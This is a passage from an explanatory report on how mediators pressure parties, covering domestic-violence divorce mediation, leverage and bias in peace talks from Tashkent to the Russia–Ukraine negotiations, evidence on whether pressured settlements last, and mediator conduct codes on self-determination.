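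Some advocates for victims want to keep these cases out of mediation altogether. They argue that violence makes the relationship inherently unequal, so a victim may accept terms that leave her and the children in danger. StopVAW's *Mediation* (2019), guidance for people drafting new laws, warns that even offering mediation in such cases can be dangerous. A woman may agree to mediate because her husband wants her to, and later agree to $25,000 for the same reason. Screening's poor record of detecting violence strengthens the advocates' case, since a programme cannot adapt to violence it has not noticed.

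Supporters of adapted mediation reply that a blanket ban assumes no victim can speak up for herself or her children, and that courts can be frightening too. In *A systematic review of qualitative studies*, mothers reported having to share waiting rooms with their abusers and facing hostile questioning, and some said their own lawyers coached them to play down the violence. In China, according to *How Judges Gaslight Domestic Violence Victims in Divorce Trials*, judges refused first requests for divorce even where there had been violence, partly because their performance evaluations rewarded such refusals. A victim barred from mediation might also settle directly with her husband, without anyone asking whether she is afraid.

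The Washington trial supports offering mediation to victims who want it, as long as trained staff ask each parent separately and keep the two apart, but it gives no reason to force anyone to attend. In an early Denver project described in *Family mediation*, about a third of people refused free mediation, and the women who refused mostly said that they did not trust their partner or wanted to avoid contact. Compulsory mediation would override that choice. In *Addressing Domestic Violence in Mediation*, McCutcheon (2021) argues that many family courts still fail to protect victims because of poor screening or poor laws. Few of these courts are likely to have the guards and escorts used in Washington.

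Changing what a court would order can also help someone whose case never reaches court. Since June 2025, Australian courts have had to consider the economic effect of family violence when they divide a couple's property. In October 2025, the British government said it would repeal the presumption in English law that a child benefits from both parents' involvement. Repeal would make it harder for a conciliator to tell a frightened mother that a judge is bound to order contact.

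But the prospect of doing better in court doesn't remove the fear of going there. If a rule like Australia's raised the wife's likely share of the savings from $60,000 to $70,000, the least she would accept would rise from $20,000 to $30,000. Her husband would have to offer $5,000 more than before, and she would still give up more than half of what a judge would award her.

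## Leverage on the weaker side in peace talks

A government that mediates a war can often change what will happen if the talks fail, since it may supply one side's weapons or be able to cut off the other side's trade. Scholars call this leverage, a mediator's power to reward a party for agreeing or punish it for refusing. A divorce mediator, by contrast, can tell a frightened wife what a court might order but can't control the court.

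Governments that mediate usually also want something for themselves. Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, concluded from eight cases that mediators are seldom indifferent to the terms. The Soviet Union mediated between India and Pakistan at Tashkent in 1966 partly to limit Chinese influence in Pakistan. Pakistan knew that Moscow was closer to India but accepted its help because it thought Moscow could bring India to an agreement.

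Nobody publishes a settlement rate for mediators in peace talks, but Zartman and Touval found that these mediators staked their reputations on success and feared failure more than the parties did. They therefore have much the same reason as a court mediator to take concessions from whichever side will make them.

### Where leverage comes from

According to Zartman and Touval, a mediator's leverage comes mainly from the parties' own need for a way out of the conflict. A mediator can use this need by threatening to give up, as Soviet premier Aleksei Kosygin did at Tashkent.

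A mediator can also press one side by backing the other, or threatening to. In the 1979 talks on ending white rule in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, Britain threatened to back a settlement that the white government had already made with more moderate African leaders. This put pressure on the guerrilla movements, which the settlement had left out.

A mediator can also pay a reluctant party to settle. Carnevale and Choi, in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, describe how Yugoslavia was reluctant to give up the port of Trieste to Italy in 1954 until the United States promised aid to build another port down the coast.

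A mediator's leverage has limits. A mediator that cuts off an ally loses influence over it, and the ally may decide it can manage without the help. A mediator also cannot safely promise one side more than the other will deliver.

Some kinds of pressure also do more than others to make a deal possible. Suppose two states are fighting over a province worth 100. If they fight on, the weaker expects to end up with 40 and the stronger with 60, but each would lose 10 in the fighting. The weaker side would therefore accept at least 30 and the stronger at least 50, so any deal that gives the weaker side between 30 and 50 is acceptable to both.

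Now suppose the mediator says it will stop arming the weaker side. The weaker side would then expect only 20 from the war and would accept 10, but the stronger side would expect 80 and hold out for 70. The weaker side could get between 10 and 30, a range no wider than before but shifted 20 points in the stronger side's favour. The threat makes agreement easier only if the stronger side doesn't raise its demands to match. If the mediator instead imposed sanctions that took another 10 off what the stronger side would gain by fighting on, that side would accept 40, and the range for the weaker side would widen to between 30 and 60.

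Zartman and Touval think a mediator may need to strengthen the losing side for a while. Both sides look for a way out when neither can win, and a party that has lost outright may try to overturn the result later.

A party might want a mediator who favours its enemy, because that mediator may be able to get the enemy to agree. Black Rhodesian leaders suspected that Britain and the United States sympathised with the white settlers, and cooperated partly because these mediators might be able to get the settlers to agree. In *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, Zartman (2008) argues that bias is useful provided the other side can expect the mediator to bring the party it favours to an agreement.

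### When does bias help?

Mediators often warn a party that unless it makes a concession, its enemy will fight. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, asks when the party should believe the warning.

Suppose North holds 60% of a valley. South may be ready to fight unless it gets 55%, or it may be bluffing and willing to accept its present 40%. If North concedes what South demands, it keeps 45%. If it stands firm, it keeps 60% when South is bluffing and gets the equivalent of 20% when South fights. North thinks there is a 30% chance that South will fight, so standing firm is worth 48% on average, and it refuses to concede.

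Suppose an envoy tells North that South will fight for the land. If she cares only about peace, North has no reason to believe her, because a concession removes the risk of war and she would give the same warning whatever she had learned. An envoy who favoured South would also say this. North can believe an envoy who wants it to keep the land, because she would have told it to stand firm if she thought South was bluffing. But if her bias is too strong, she may tell North to stand firm when it ought to give way.

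Kydd uses this argument to explain two cases. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had an envoy warn Argentina's military ruler that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The ruler replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig sympathised with Britain and would have wanted Argentina to believe the warning even if it were false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Russia was friendly to Serbia, so its warning was more credible. Kydd acknowledges that others doubt both that Russia was still on Milošević's side and that the invasion threat mattered.

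Kydd's theory predicts that the side the mediator favours will make larger concessions than it would with an unbiased mediator. Kydd cites a study by Christopher Gelpi of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which the challenger did worse if it was allied to the mediator. But Kydd's model covers only warnings about the enemy. A government that threatens to withhold weapons from one side doesn't need that side to trust its judgement of anyone's resolve.

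Favretto (2009), in *Should Peacemakers Take Sides?*, looks at great powers that could enforce an agreement militarily. If the power strongly favours one side, both sides are sure it would use force to uphold a deal, so they are likely to settle. If it favours that side only somewhat, they doubt it would fight, and the talks tend to fail. An unbiased power does better than a somewhat biased one because it looks for terms that both sides can accept. Favretto supports the argument with American and British interventions in the Balkans.

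In civil wars, one side is a recognised government and the other is usually a weaker rebel group. Svensson (2013) argues in *Research on Bias in Mediation* that a government may fear that rebels will use the recognition and power they gain from a deal against it, and that rebels can ease this fear by accepting a mediator who favours the government. In data on civil wars from 1989 to 2003, he found that such mediators were particularly effective at getting settlements. Their agreements were more likely to include amnesties for the government side, which may make peace easier to reach but let people who committed abuses go free. Mediators who favoured the rebels more often got agreements with political power-sharing and outside security guarantees.

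Svensson's view of neutral mediators is closer to the charge against court mediators. He argues in *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009) that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end, so they have an incentive to rush an agreement even if that makes it worse, while biased mediators take more care to protect their own side.

These theories imply different targets for pressure, though most of the research counts agreements and their terms instead of recording whom the mediator pressed.

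| Theory | When it expects agreement | Whom the mediator would probably press |
|---|---|---|
| Zartman and Touval | The mediator can deliver the side it is close to | Its dependent ally, strong or weak |
| Kydd | The mediator moderately favours the side it is warning | Its ally, if the ally holds what the enemy wants |
| Favretto | A great power is strongly biased or has no bias | A strongly biased power: the other side, if it blocks the deal |
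| Svensson, pro-government mediator | The government fears that rebels will exploit a deal | The government to share power, the rebels to accept safeguards |
| Svensson, neutral mediator | The mediator mainly wants the war to end | Whoever can close the deal soonest |

The weaker party has the most to fear from the neutral mediator in the last row, because it may be the party least able to wait. But a neutral mediator can also protect it. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2010), in *Mediation and Peace*, show mathematically that a mediator with no enforcement power can do as well as an arbitrator who has such power. The mediator makes recommendations that don't reveal to a strong party that its opponent is weak, so the strong party goes along with them. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* argues that giving each side a friend among the mediators has advantages that no single mediator can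 offer.

### Pressing the stronger side: Israel in 1975

After the 1973 war, Israel held most of Egypt's Sinai peninsula. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger shuttled between the two governments to arrange a partial withdrawal, but the talks broke down in March 1975. President Gerald Ford wrote to Israeli Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin of his "profound disappointment" at Israel's attitude and announced a reassessment of American policy. The United States delayed military deliveries and postponed its decision on Israel's aid requests. Zartman and Touval count this among the rare examples of effective leverage.

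Ford's government blamed Israel for being inflexible. Rabin's government replied that Egypt wanted strategic mountain passes and oil fields but would not formally renounce war in return. Ford also had critics at home, where 76 senators signed a letter in May urging him to meet Israel's military and economic needs.

In September Israel agreed to leave the passes and the oil fields. Carnevale and Choi note that the United States made this easier by promising to supply oil if Israel could not buy enough elsewhere. It also promised large amounts of aid. Egypt allowed cargo bound for Israel through the Suez Canal.

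Israel had the stronger army and held the disputed land. The United States could still press it because Israel relied on American weapons, so dependence seems to explain the pressure in this case better than weakness does. But Israel also had influential friends in Washington and got a lot in return for its concessions, advantages that many dependent allies would lack.

### Deadlines and threats: Darfur in 2006

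Rebels in Darfur, in western Sudan, took up arms against the government in 2003. The government fought back with its army and with militias known as the Janjaweed, and about two million people fled their homes. The African Union mediated peace talks in Abuja, Nigeria.

After months of little progress, the mediators gave the parties an 86-page draft agreement on 25 April 2006 and five days to accept it. The UN Security Council had endorsed the deadline. The Council imposed sanctions on an air force officer, a militia leader and two rebel commanders on the day the draft came out.

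The government said it would sign, while the rebels wanted more time and better terms. Robert Zoellick, the American deputy secretary of state, flew in to rescue the talks. He won some changes for the rebels, including firmer numbers for the fighters the security forces would take in, and pressed their leaders hard to sign. Minni Minnawi, whose faction had the most fighters, signed on 5 May. A rival leader, Abdel Wahid al-Nur, and a third group, the Justice and Equality Movement, refused. Abdel Wahid wanted more compensation for victims and stronger guarantees that the Janjaweed would disarm. The African Union gave those who refused until the end of May to sign and threatened them with sanctions.

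President George W. Bush described the agreement as a step toward peace, and the Sudanese government said it had accepted the text despite reservations. The African Union argued that people in Darfur could not wait for a better one, but much of the fighting continued. Laurie Nathan, a member of the African Union's mediation team, later criticised what he called deadline diplomacy. He said that foreign governments paying for the talks wanted a quick result, and that the repeated deadlines left the mediators little chance to help the parties negotiate with each other.

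The threats at the end were aimed at the rebels, who were the weaker side but were also blocking the deal. Once the government had accepted the draft, anyone who wanted a deal had to get the rebels to sign. A party can therefore shift pressure onto its opponent by accepting a draft first, especially if it doubts that anyone will enforce its promises. This may be why Abdel Wahid cared so much about guarantees. The haste fits Svensson's account of neutral mediators, though much of it came from governments outside the mediation team.

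### The United States between Russia and Ukraine

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It held about a fifth of the country when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, promising to end the war quickly. The United States was then Ukraine's most important arms supplier and also wanted to mediate.

In February 2025 Trump told President Volodymyr Zelensky on camera that he didn't "have the cards." Days later the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence. Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg compared the cutoff to hitting a mule with a plank to get its attention. On 11 March Ukraine agreed to a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States restored the aid and intelligence. The pressure had worked on the party that depended on the mediator, but the war went on because Russia did not accept the ceasefire.

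Washington later pressed Russia too. In October 2025 it imposed sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies, citing President Vladimir Putin's refusal to end the war. The next month it produced a 28-point plan under which Ukraine would leave the part of the Donetsk region it still held, limit its army to 600,000 troops and give up joining NATO. Trump gave Ukraine about a week to accept, then dropped the deadline. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the plan drew on ideas from both sides, while critics called it a Russian wish list.

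Neither Ukraine nor Russia was happy with the mediators by September 2026. Zadorozhnyy (2026), in *Ukraine, Russia are done with Steve Witkoff. Trump sees no problem*, reports that Ukrainian officials saw little American willingness to increase pressure on Russia, and that the Kremlin blamed the envoy Steve Witkoff for failing to make Ukraine give up land that Russia could not capture. Each side wanted more leverage over the other, as Zartman and Touval would expect.

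Witkoff had told Putin that month that their meetings were among "the best and most unforgettable moments of my life." By Kydd's reasoning, such remarks make an envoy less useful in Kyiv. If he warns Ukraine that Russia will fight on until it gets the rest of Donetsk, Ukrainians may suspect that he would say so even if it weren't true.

In November 2026 Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi for their first joint talks in nine months. Russia still demanded the rest of Donetsk, according to *Day one in Abu Dhabi* (Zoria, 2026). Zelensky said the United States had offered security guarantees "similar" to NATO membership if Ukraine gave up the Donbas, the eastern area made up of Donetsk and Luhansk. *Zelensky Rejects Idea of Ceding Donbas Amid Russia-Ukraine Talks in Abu Dhabi* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes his objection that nobody wanted a merely "similar" answer about the Donbas.

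The Americans then asked about NATO membership itself. Zelensky recounted the question: "If Ukraine joins NATO, will Ukraine withdraw from Donbas?" (Percival, 2026, *Zelensky says U.S. raised territory-for-NATO trade-off*). *US floated idea of Ukraine ceding Donbas for NATO membership, Zelenskiy says* (Harmash, 2026) notes that this was the first time the talks had linked the two. The Americans made no concrete proposal, but Trump had ruled out membership as recently as August 2025, so Ukraine may have got a better offer by refusing the earlier ones.

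Russia claimed to hold parts of the Donbas that Ukraine controls, but Zelensky said the American mediators had confirmed Ukraine's account of the facts, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Russia claimed in Abu Dhabi to hold Donbas land Ukraine controls*.

The American government presents itself as an intermediary, and Rubio said in October that its only focus was stopping the war. He also pointed out that every NATO member would have to agree to admit Ukraine. That makes the new offer hard to rely on, because Ukraine could withdraw from fortified towns within months and then find that one member had vetoed its entry. Putin has long called Ukrainian membership a red line, so he might also reject the trade.

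Both sides have faced pressure in this case, but Ukraine faced the quickest and most direct measure, the suspension of American arms and intelligence. Ukraine was both the weaker party and the one dependent on the United States, so this case alone cannot show which mattered more. Israel's experience suggests that dependence did. By late 2025 European governments were paying for much of the American weaponry that Ukraine received, which may have left Washington with less to withhold and more reason to make offers.

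### When refusing costs more

The best defence of pressing the weaker side is that in war it may lose more by refusing. Suppose a state holds 30 towns in a disputed province, is losing three a year, and is offered a settlement that lets it keep 24. The offer is unjust, but if the state refused, after three years it would have only 21 towns and many more dead. A mediator who pressed it to accept could be helping it, even though the attacker would get six towns for nothing.

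The objection to pressing the weaker side is that it rewards aggression. The attacker and other governments with territorial claims learn that they can gain through talks what they haven't taken by force. The builder who got $4,000 by packing his bag learned a similar lesson, but here the next threat may be made against a country that had no part in the talks. The state that gives up six towns may also lose the defences that protected the other 24.

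A mediator that tells the weaker side it will lose more territory is giving honest advice if those losses would happen whatever the mediator did. If they would happen only because the mediator was going to stop sending shells, it is making a threat and presenting it as a forecast. The United States was in this position in March 2025, when it could both tell Ukraine that its prospects were poor and worsen them by stopping military aid. A mediator has no duty to arm anyone forever, but if it wants to stop paying, it should tell its ally plainly, so that the ally can look for other suppliers before deciding what to concede.

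People who would live under a peace deal may also disagree with their leaders about whether peace is worth the concessions. Zelensky says Ukraine is unwilling to retreat from its territory, but he would put the question to a referendum if Ukraine received a full package of security guarantees, a well-funded army and money to rebuild, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Floated Idea of Ukraine Ceding Donbas for NATO Membership, Zelenskiy Says* (2026). A vote would let Ukrainians reject a deal their government had accepted under pressure, though they would be voting under the same threat of more war.

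## Whether settlements reached under pressure last

Ukrainians might get to vote on a peace deal in a referendum. Most people who settle a dispute don't get a second chance to reject the deal, but they can still stop paying, ignore the visiting schedule or go back to court. If many of them do, the settlement rate overstates how many disputes have ended, because some will soon start again.

People arguing about pressure often mix up three questions: whether it makes agreement more likely, what the parties think of it, and whether they keep to the terms. The answers can differ. For example, a tired plaintiff may sign because the mediator pressed her, resent the pressure for years, and still keep to the terms.

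### Does pressing get agreements?

In *The effects of neutral, evaluative, and pressing mediator strategies*, the study of 100 civil mediations, pressing mediators got more agreements than neutral ones but fewer than evaluative ones. Mediators using any of the three strategies got more agreements when they stuck to it throughout. Wissler adds that pressing worked best when mediators announced at the start that they would press and then did so.

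The type of case may explain part of the gap. Contract and employment disputes settled less often than car accident and malpractice claims. In the 62 cases that Wall and Chan-Serafin described, mediators often hardly pressed the parties in contract and employment cases. If the same was true here, the neutral mediators had cases that were harder to settle.

A study from Israel seems to point the other way. For *What makes court-referred mediation effective?*, Galin had observers sit in on 103 mediations at the Tel Aviv labour court and write down the sentences in which anyone used a tactic. Three raters then sorted these into pressure tactics, such as "We'll finish this in court", and soft tactics, such as "The gap is small". The more the soft tactics outnumbered the pressure tactics, the more likely the case was to settle.

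Galin thinks this contradicts Wall and Chan-Serafin, but the ratio includes everyone's tactics. Pressure from the mediators made up about 11% of all tactics, while pressure from the two sides made up 29%. The result therefore largely reflects whether the parties threatened each other. It is also partly circular, because the soft tactics included "Tell them we are almost ready to close a deal," which people tend to say when a deal is already close.

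The American Bar Association's review of 47 studies included 18 on pressing and settlement. Wissler (2018), in *2017 Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force*, counted the effects that researchers had found for both pressing and eliciting, or asking the parties for their own solutions.

| Mediator's approach and what it affected | Worse | No effect | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing: settlement and related outcomes | 5 | 14 | 11 |
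| Pressing: parties' views and relationships | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Eliciting: settlement and related outcomes | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Eliciting: parties' views and relationships | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Some studies appear in more than one column because they found different effects for different actions or groups, and the table counts weak and strong studies equally. Still, the first row gives little support to the idea that pressing reliably gets settlements. Eliciting has the better record, though from far fewer studies.

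Pressing may work best when the parties are hostile. In one of the studies that Wissler reviewed, Lim and Carnevale found that heavy pressing was associated with more settlement when the parties were hostile and less when they were not. In labour disputes, a mediator's threat to quit was associated with more settlements when hostility was high but fewer when the two sides were already close to agreement, presumably because they had little use for a mediator who threatened to leave.

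### What the parties think of it

The only result in the table's second row that favours pressing comes from a simulated quarrel between roommates, mediated by people with about four hours of training. In real disputes, pressure either made no difference to the parties' opinions or was associated with worse ones.

In community mediation, parties under more pressure to settle were less satisfied with both the session and the outcome. In smaller civil claims, parties thought the process less fair when the mediator strongly favoured a particular settlement, although they were no less satisfied. The link with fairness was clear among plaintiffs but not defendants, which may be because mediators press plaintiffs harder, as Wall and Chan-Serafin observed.

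In the 100 civil cases, parties were also less satisfied when the mediator criticised the other side, perhaps because they guessed that the mediator was criticising them to the other side too.

### Who pays after small claims mediation

The best-known evidence that mediated settlements last comes from small claims courts in Maine. McEwen and Maiman (1984), in *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, followed 316 cases in which the defendant ended up owing something, nearly always money. By the last interview, 81% of defendants who had settled in mediation had paid in full, compared with about 45% of those who had not tried mediation and were ordered to pay by a judge. In the mediated group 7% had paid nothing, compared with 35% in the other group.

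Some judges sent every contested case to a mediator. Defendants who had no choice about mediating paid in full almost as often (78%) as those who had chosen it (82%), so any tendency of cooperative people both to choose mediation and to pay their debts seems to explain little of the payment rate.

Neil Vidmar offered another explanation, that defendants who admit owing part of the claim are more likely to settle and to pay, whatever the mediator does. A defendant sued for $750, for example, may admit to owing $500, leaving $250 in dispute. A reply to Vidmar, *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics*, accepts that features of the case matter but concludes that the choice between mediation and trial still predicted payment better than any of them.

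Mediated settlements were also smaller, averaging 55% of the claim, compared with 80% for judgments. On a $400 claim, that is $220 instead of $320. If 81% of defendants pay settlements and 45% pay judgments, the plaintiff collects an average of about $178 by settling and $144 by winning in court, ignoring part payments. Settling for $100 less could therefore leave her better off. Plaintiffs accepted even less in exchange for immediate payment, settling for 39% of the claim on average.

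McEwen and Maiman found that defendants who thought the outcome unfair were less likely to pay anything. But among defendants who had agreed to a settlement, with or without a mediator, 75% of those who thought it unfair still paid in full, not far below the 83% of those who thought it fair. McEwen and Maiman suggest that people feel bound by a deal they could have refused, even if they gave in under pressure.

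None of this shows that the plaintiffs were treated well. A plaintiff who accepts too little has nothing to pay, so she cannot break the agreement even if she regrets it. One Maine plaintiff who considered her settlement unfair said, "By then I was worn down; I was tired of it." If the defendant paid, her case counted as full compliance. Payment records can help show that a mediator pushed a defendant into promising too much, but they are nearly useless for detecting pressure on a plaintiff to give up part of her claim.

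The Maine study also compared mediation with trial rather than hard mediators with gentle ones, as most research on compliance does. Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* combined five studies and found that mediation modestly improved compliance, as the parties perceived it. Only one of the five assigned cases at random, and none looked at purely evaluative mediators.

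### Neighbours and parents

It is harder to judge whether an agreement has lasted when people have promised to behave differently. Pruitt and colleagues recorded 73 community mediations and interviewed the parties again four to eight months later (*Long-Term Success in Mediation*, 1993). How well an agreement had solved the immediate problem did not predict whether people kept to it.

How the respondent (the person complained about) viewed the session was a better guide to later outcomes. When respondents felt the mediation had been fair and all the problems had come out, complainants later reported better compliance, better relations and fewer new problems.

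This suggests that a mediator who hurries a respondent into signing, and cuts short his side of the story, might get an agreement that the respondent then ignores. But the evidence for this is indirect. According to Wissler, the same researchers found no difference in compliance between agreements reached with mediators who focused on settlement and those reached with mediators who focused on the parties' relationship.

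Kressel and colleagues (1994) did find a difference, in custody cases between parents in severe conflict. Some mediators focused mainly on getting a settlement. They kept to a narrow set of issues, asked little about the parents' circumstances, and made proposals too early and too insistently. Others tried to work out what was causing the conflict before they proposed anything. The second group got more settlements, and fewer of their cases went back to court, although the average number of court actions was no lower. If this holds more widely, mediators who are judged on their settlement rate may lower it by focusing on settlement.

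A later study of custody mediation in Maryland, which Wissler also reviewed, examined how much mediators directed the parents, for example by giving opinions or telling them how to act. Parents whose mediators were more directive were no more likely to reach agreement, but their cases had more adversarial motions afterwards, in which one parent asks the court to act against the other. The researchers accounted for hostility, the complexity of the case and the parents' earlier attitudes. But parents with more directive mediators were no more likely to say, six months later, that new problems had arisen or that someone had not followed through.

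An agreement can work well and still need changing later. *Child custody mediation and litigation* (2001) reports on families 12 years after researchers randomly assigned them to mediate or litigate. Parents who did not live with their children stayed more involved with them if they had mediated, without more conflict between the parents. According to Resolution Systems Institute, those who mediated had also changed their arrangements 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.3 times for those who litigated. Many of those changes were probably sensible, since a plan that suits a two-year-old is unlikely to suit a fourteen-year-old.

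### Asking the parties for ideas

The most careful work on what mediators do and what happens later comes from small claims cases in Maryland. For *What works in alternative dispute resolution?* (2019), Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter had observers code the behaviour of mediators and parties during each session. The parties answered questions before and after the session and again some months later, and researchers checked the court records a year after the case.

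The Maryland Judiciary's *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* reports that cases were more likely to settle when mediators did more eliciting, which meant asking the parties to suggest solutions and then asking how those solutions might work for them. These cases were also less likely to return to court within a year for an enforcement action, in which one party asks the court to make the other comply.

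Suppose a tenant owes her landlord $600, and a mediator quickly settles the case by talking her into paying $100 a month. If she can afford only $40 a month, she will miss payments and the landlord will be back in court within months. The mediator would have learned her limit by asking what she could afford.

By contrast, the more of the session the parties spent in caucus, the more likely the case was to come back for enforcement, and the more likely they were to say the mediator had pressured them into a solution. This is about the closest the research comes to showing that small claims settlements reached under pressure break down. However, a mediator may separate people because they cannot stand each other, and such people may be more likely to default anyway.

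Mediators who offered opinions or argued for their own solutions got about as many agreements as other mediators. Months later, the parties in their cases were less satisfied with the outcome and less likely to say it was working, though Wissler reports that these parties were no more likely to be back in court.

In a related Maryland study, researchers offered mediation to randomly chosen parties. Resolution Systems Institute reports that people who reached an agreement in mediation returned for enforcement less often than everyone else, including those who had settled on their own. Only the offer of mediation was random, so the people who reached an agreement may just have had easier disputes.

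### After the mediator leaves a war

A court can enforce a small claims settlement, but there may be nobody to enforce a peace agreement once the mediator loses interest. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, found that ceasefires between states were more likely to break down if they were reached under outside pressure. They argue that states stop fighting for good when the war has shown them what more fighting would bring. If outsiders halt the war before then, each side can still believe it would do better next time.

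Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without Peace?*, found a similar trade-off in international crises. Mediation made peace more likely in the short term, but mediated crises were more likely to recur later, especially when the mediator had used leverage.

The earlier example of two states fighting over a province worth 100 shows how this can happen. The stronger state would accept no less than 50, but sanctions that make further fighting more costly lower that minimum to 40, so it signs a deal for 45. If the mediator later lifts the sanctions and would not restore them, the state can again expect 50 from a war, which is more than the deal gives it, so it has a reason to start one.

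The agreements in Sinai and Darfur fit this pattern. Israel signed the Sinai agreement in 1975 under heavy American pressure. American aid continued, and the agreement held until a full peace treaty replaced it in 1979. Minni Minnawi, the main rebel leader to sign the Darfur agreement, signed under heavy pressure in 2006, and by the end of 2010 his forces were fighting the government again.

How successful forceful mediation appears depends largely on when researchers measure the outcome. Wissler's review cites work by Bercovitch and Lee, who found that forceful mediators generally succeeded more often in international disputes, but they counted a ceasefire as a success. That choice is defensible, since a truce that collapses after three years may still have saved thousands of lives.

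### Harder cases get more pressure

Outsiders probably press hardest to end the wars that are hardest to end, and some of those wars would have restarted anyway. This makes it hard to tell whether pressure caused a settlement to fail, and the same problem affects nearly all the evidence on pressure.

Suppose pressing raises the chance of settlement by 10 percentage points, from 70% to 80% in easy cases and from 20% to 30% in hard ones. A court has 100 cases of each kind, and its mediators press in 20 of the easy cases and 80 of the hard ones. Of the 100 cases in which they press, 40 settle. Of the 100 in which they don't, 60 settle. Someone who compared only these totals would conclude that pressing makes settlement less likely, even though it raises the chance in both kinds of case.

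The selection of cases can also make pressure look more effective than it is. One study that Wissler reviewed found more settlements when a judge was more assertive in settlement conferences. But the study covered only one judge, who called a conference only when he thought it would be productive.

Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring how hard each case is at the start. Zubek and colleagues accounted for early hostility and history of escalation in their study of community mediation, but they still suspected that stubborn parties, rather than the pressure, had caused the failures. Stubbornness may not show until the bargaining begins. Charkoudian and colleagues recorded the parties' attitudes beforehand, which helps but cannot account for a quarrel that breaks out during the session.

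The cleanest test would be to randomly assign mediators to press the parties or hold back. Simulations come close to this, but their participants don't have to live with the agreement. Wissler points out that mediators in real cases could hardly follow a script regardless of what the parties said.

A more practical design would use a court that gives each case to whichever mediator is free, as British Columbia's small claims programme did. If chance largely decides who gets which case, and some mediators habitually press parties to settle while others don't, researchers could compare how often each mediator's settlements return to court for enforcement.

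They would also have to count the cases that never settled. Suppose that 40 of 100 disputes would settle without pressure and that 36 of those settlements would last. With pressure, the same 40 settle and so do 20 doubtful cases, and 12 of those 20 settlements last. The share of settlements that last falls from 90% to 80%, but the number that last rises from 36 to 48, so critics and defenders of pressure could both cite accurate figures.

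### Pressure on one side or both

None of these studies tests whether settlements last longer when the mediator presses one party or both. The "pressing" style in the 100 civil cases, for instance, included both practices.

The Maryland custody study has the same difficulty. Its measure of directing included giving opinions in general, agreeing with one parent's position and criticising one parent's behaviour. The extra court motions might therefore have come from parents who felt the mediator had sided with the other parent, or from parents who disliked being told what to do.

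Two studies of labour disputes analysed the sides separately, but their results conflict. In the first, when mediators discussed the cost of continued disagreement, settlement was less likely in the union negotiators' data and more likely in management's. In the second, settlement was more likely after such discussion in the union data, and management's answers showed no relationship. Neither result shows whether a mediator pressed one side harder than the other in the same dispute.

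To find out whether these settlements last, researchers would have to record what the mediator said to each party separately, then ask both parties a year later whether they would sign again. Court files might show that a defendant had stopped paying, but they wouldn't show whether a plaintiff wished she had held out.

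## What the rules on self-determination forbid, and how they are enforced

A plaintiff who regrets settling can ask a court to undo the settlement by arguing that the mediator forced her into it. But the rules permit a good deal of pressure, and courts rarely side with people who complain about it.

### The main codes

The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) is the general American code, issued by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution. It defines self-determination as a "voluntary, uncoerced decision" in which each party makes free and informed choices about the process and the outcome. Mediators must not undermine it for reasons such as "higher settlement rates, egos, increased fees" or pressure from court staff, a rule that evidently reflects a concern that mediators might be tempted. The standards accept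 that a mediator cannot personally ensure that everyone chooses freely, and they have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them.

Florida's rules bind the mediators whom its courts certify or appoint. The latest version, in the Florida Supreme Court's *In re: Amendments to the Florida Rules for Certified and Court-Appointed Mediators* (2024), took effect in January 2025. Mediators must not coerce or "unduly" influence a party, or knowingly misrepresent an important fact. They must postpone the session if a party cannot decide freely, whatever the reason. They must also be even-handed and stay impartial, even while questioning whether a proposal is fair or realistic.

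A Florida mediator who spent two hours attacking the pliable side's case and five minutes attacking the other side's might therefore break the rules without lying to or threatening anyone. But the parties could not easily discover the difference, because they would be in separate rooms.

The European Code of Conduct for Mediators, which practitioners drew up in 2004 with the European Commission's help, applies only to mediators who choose to adopt it. They commit to taking imbalances of power into account and to making sure that everyone understands the terms and gives informed consent. The parties may leave at any time without giving a reason.

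Family mediators have the strictest rules. Under the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), an American code, the mediator "shall never pressure parties into settlement." This presumably doesn't forbid everything that might make someone lower a demand, such as pointing out that a father's budget doesn't add up, since the standards also let mediators give information that they are qualified to give.

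The Family Mediation Council's code for England and Wales requires mediators to stay neutral about the outcome and not to influence people toward the outcome the mediator prefers. The mediator who kept bringing up Paul's rented house would struggle to defend herself under that rule, although she never told him what she wanted.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

Once the mediator in the earlier example convinces Goliath that he has only an even chance of winning $100,000, he will accept $35,000. He now understands his position better.

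Suppose she also threatens to tell the judge that he was unreasonable, and he thinks this would cut his chance of winning to 40%. He will then accept $25,000. She has coerced him, because her threat made refusing worse for him.

Or suppose she falsely tells Goliath that David will never pay more than $40,000, when David would pay up to $65,000. The least Goliath would accept is still $35,000, but he may take the $40,000 and miss out on up to $25,000.

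Most of the rules allow a mediator to change a party's mind with true information, but not to lie or to make refusing worse for the party. Some real situations are harder to classify.

Whether a mediator may tell Goliath that he will probably lose depends on where she works and what else she says. In *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* (2026), the mediator Ellen Waldman describes how American rules on such forecasts have loosened over 25 years. Opinion 518 is the American Bar Association's *A Lawyer's Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications* (2025), which concerns lawyers who mediate.

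| Rule | May the mediator predict what a court would do? |
|---|---|
| Virginia, 2000 | No, though she may hand out general legal information |
| North Carolina, now | She may give an opinion as a last resort, if a party or lawyer asks |
| California | She may say how the law applies, but not what position to take |
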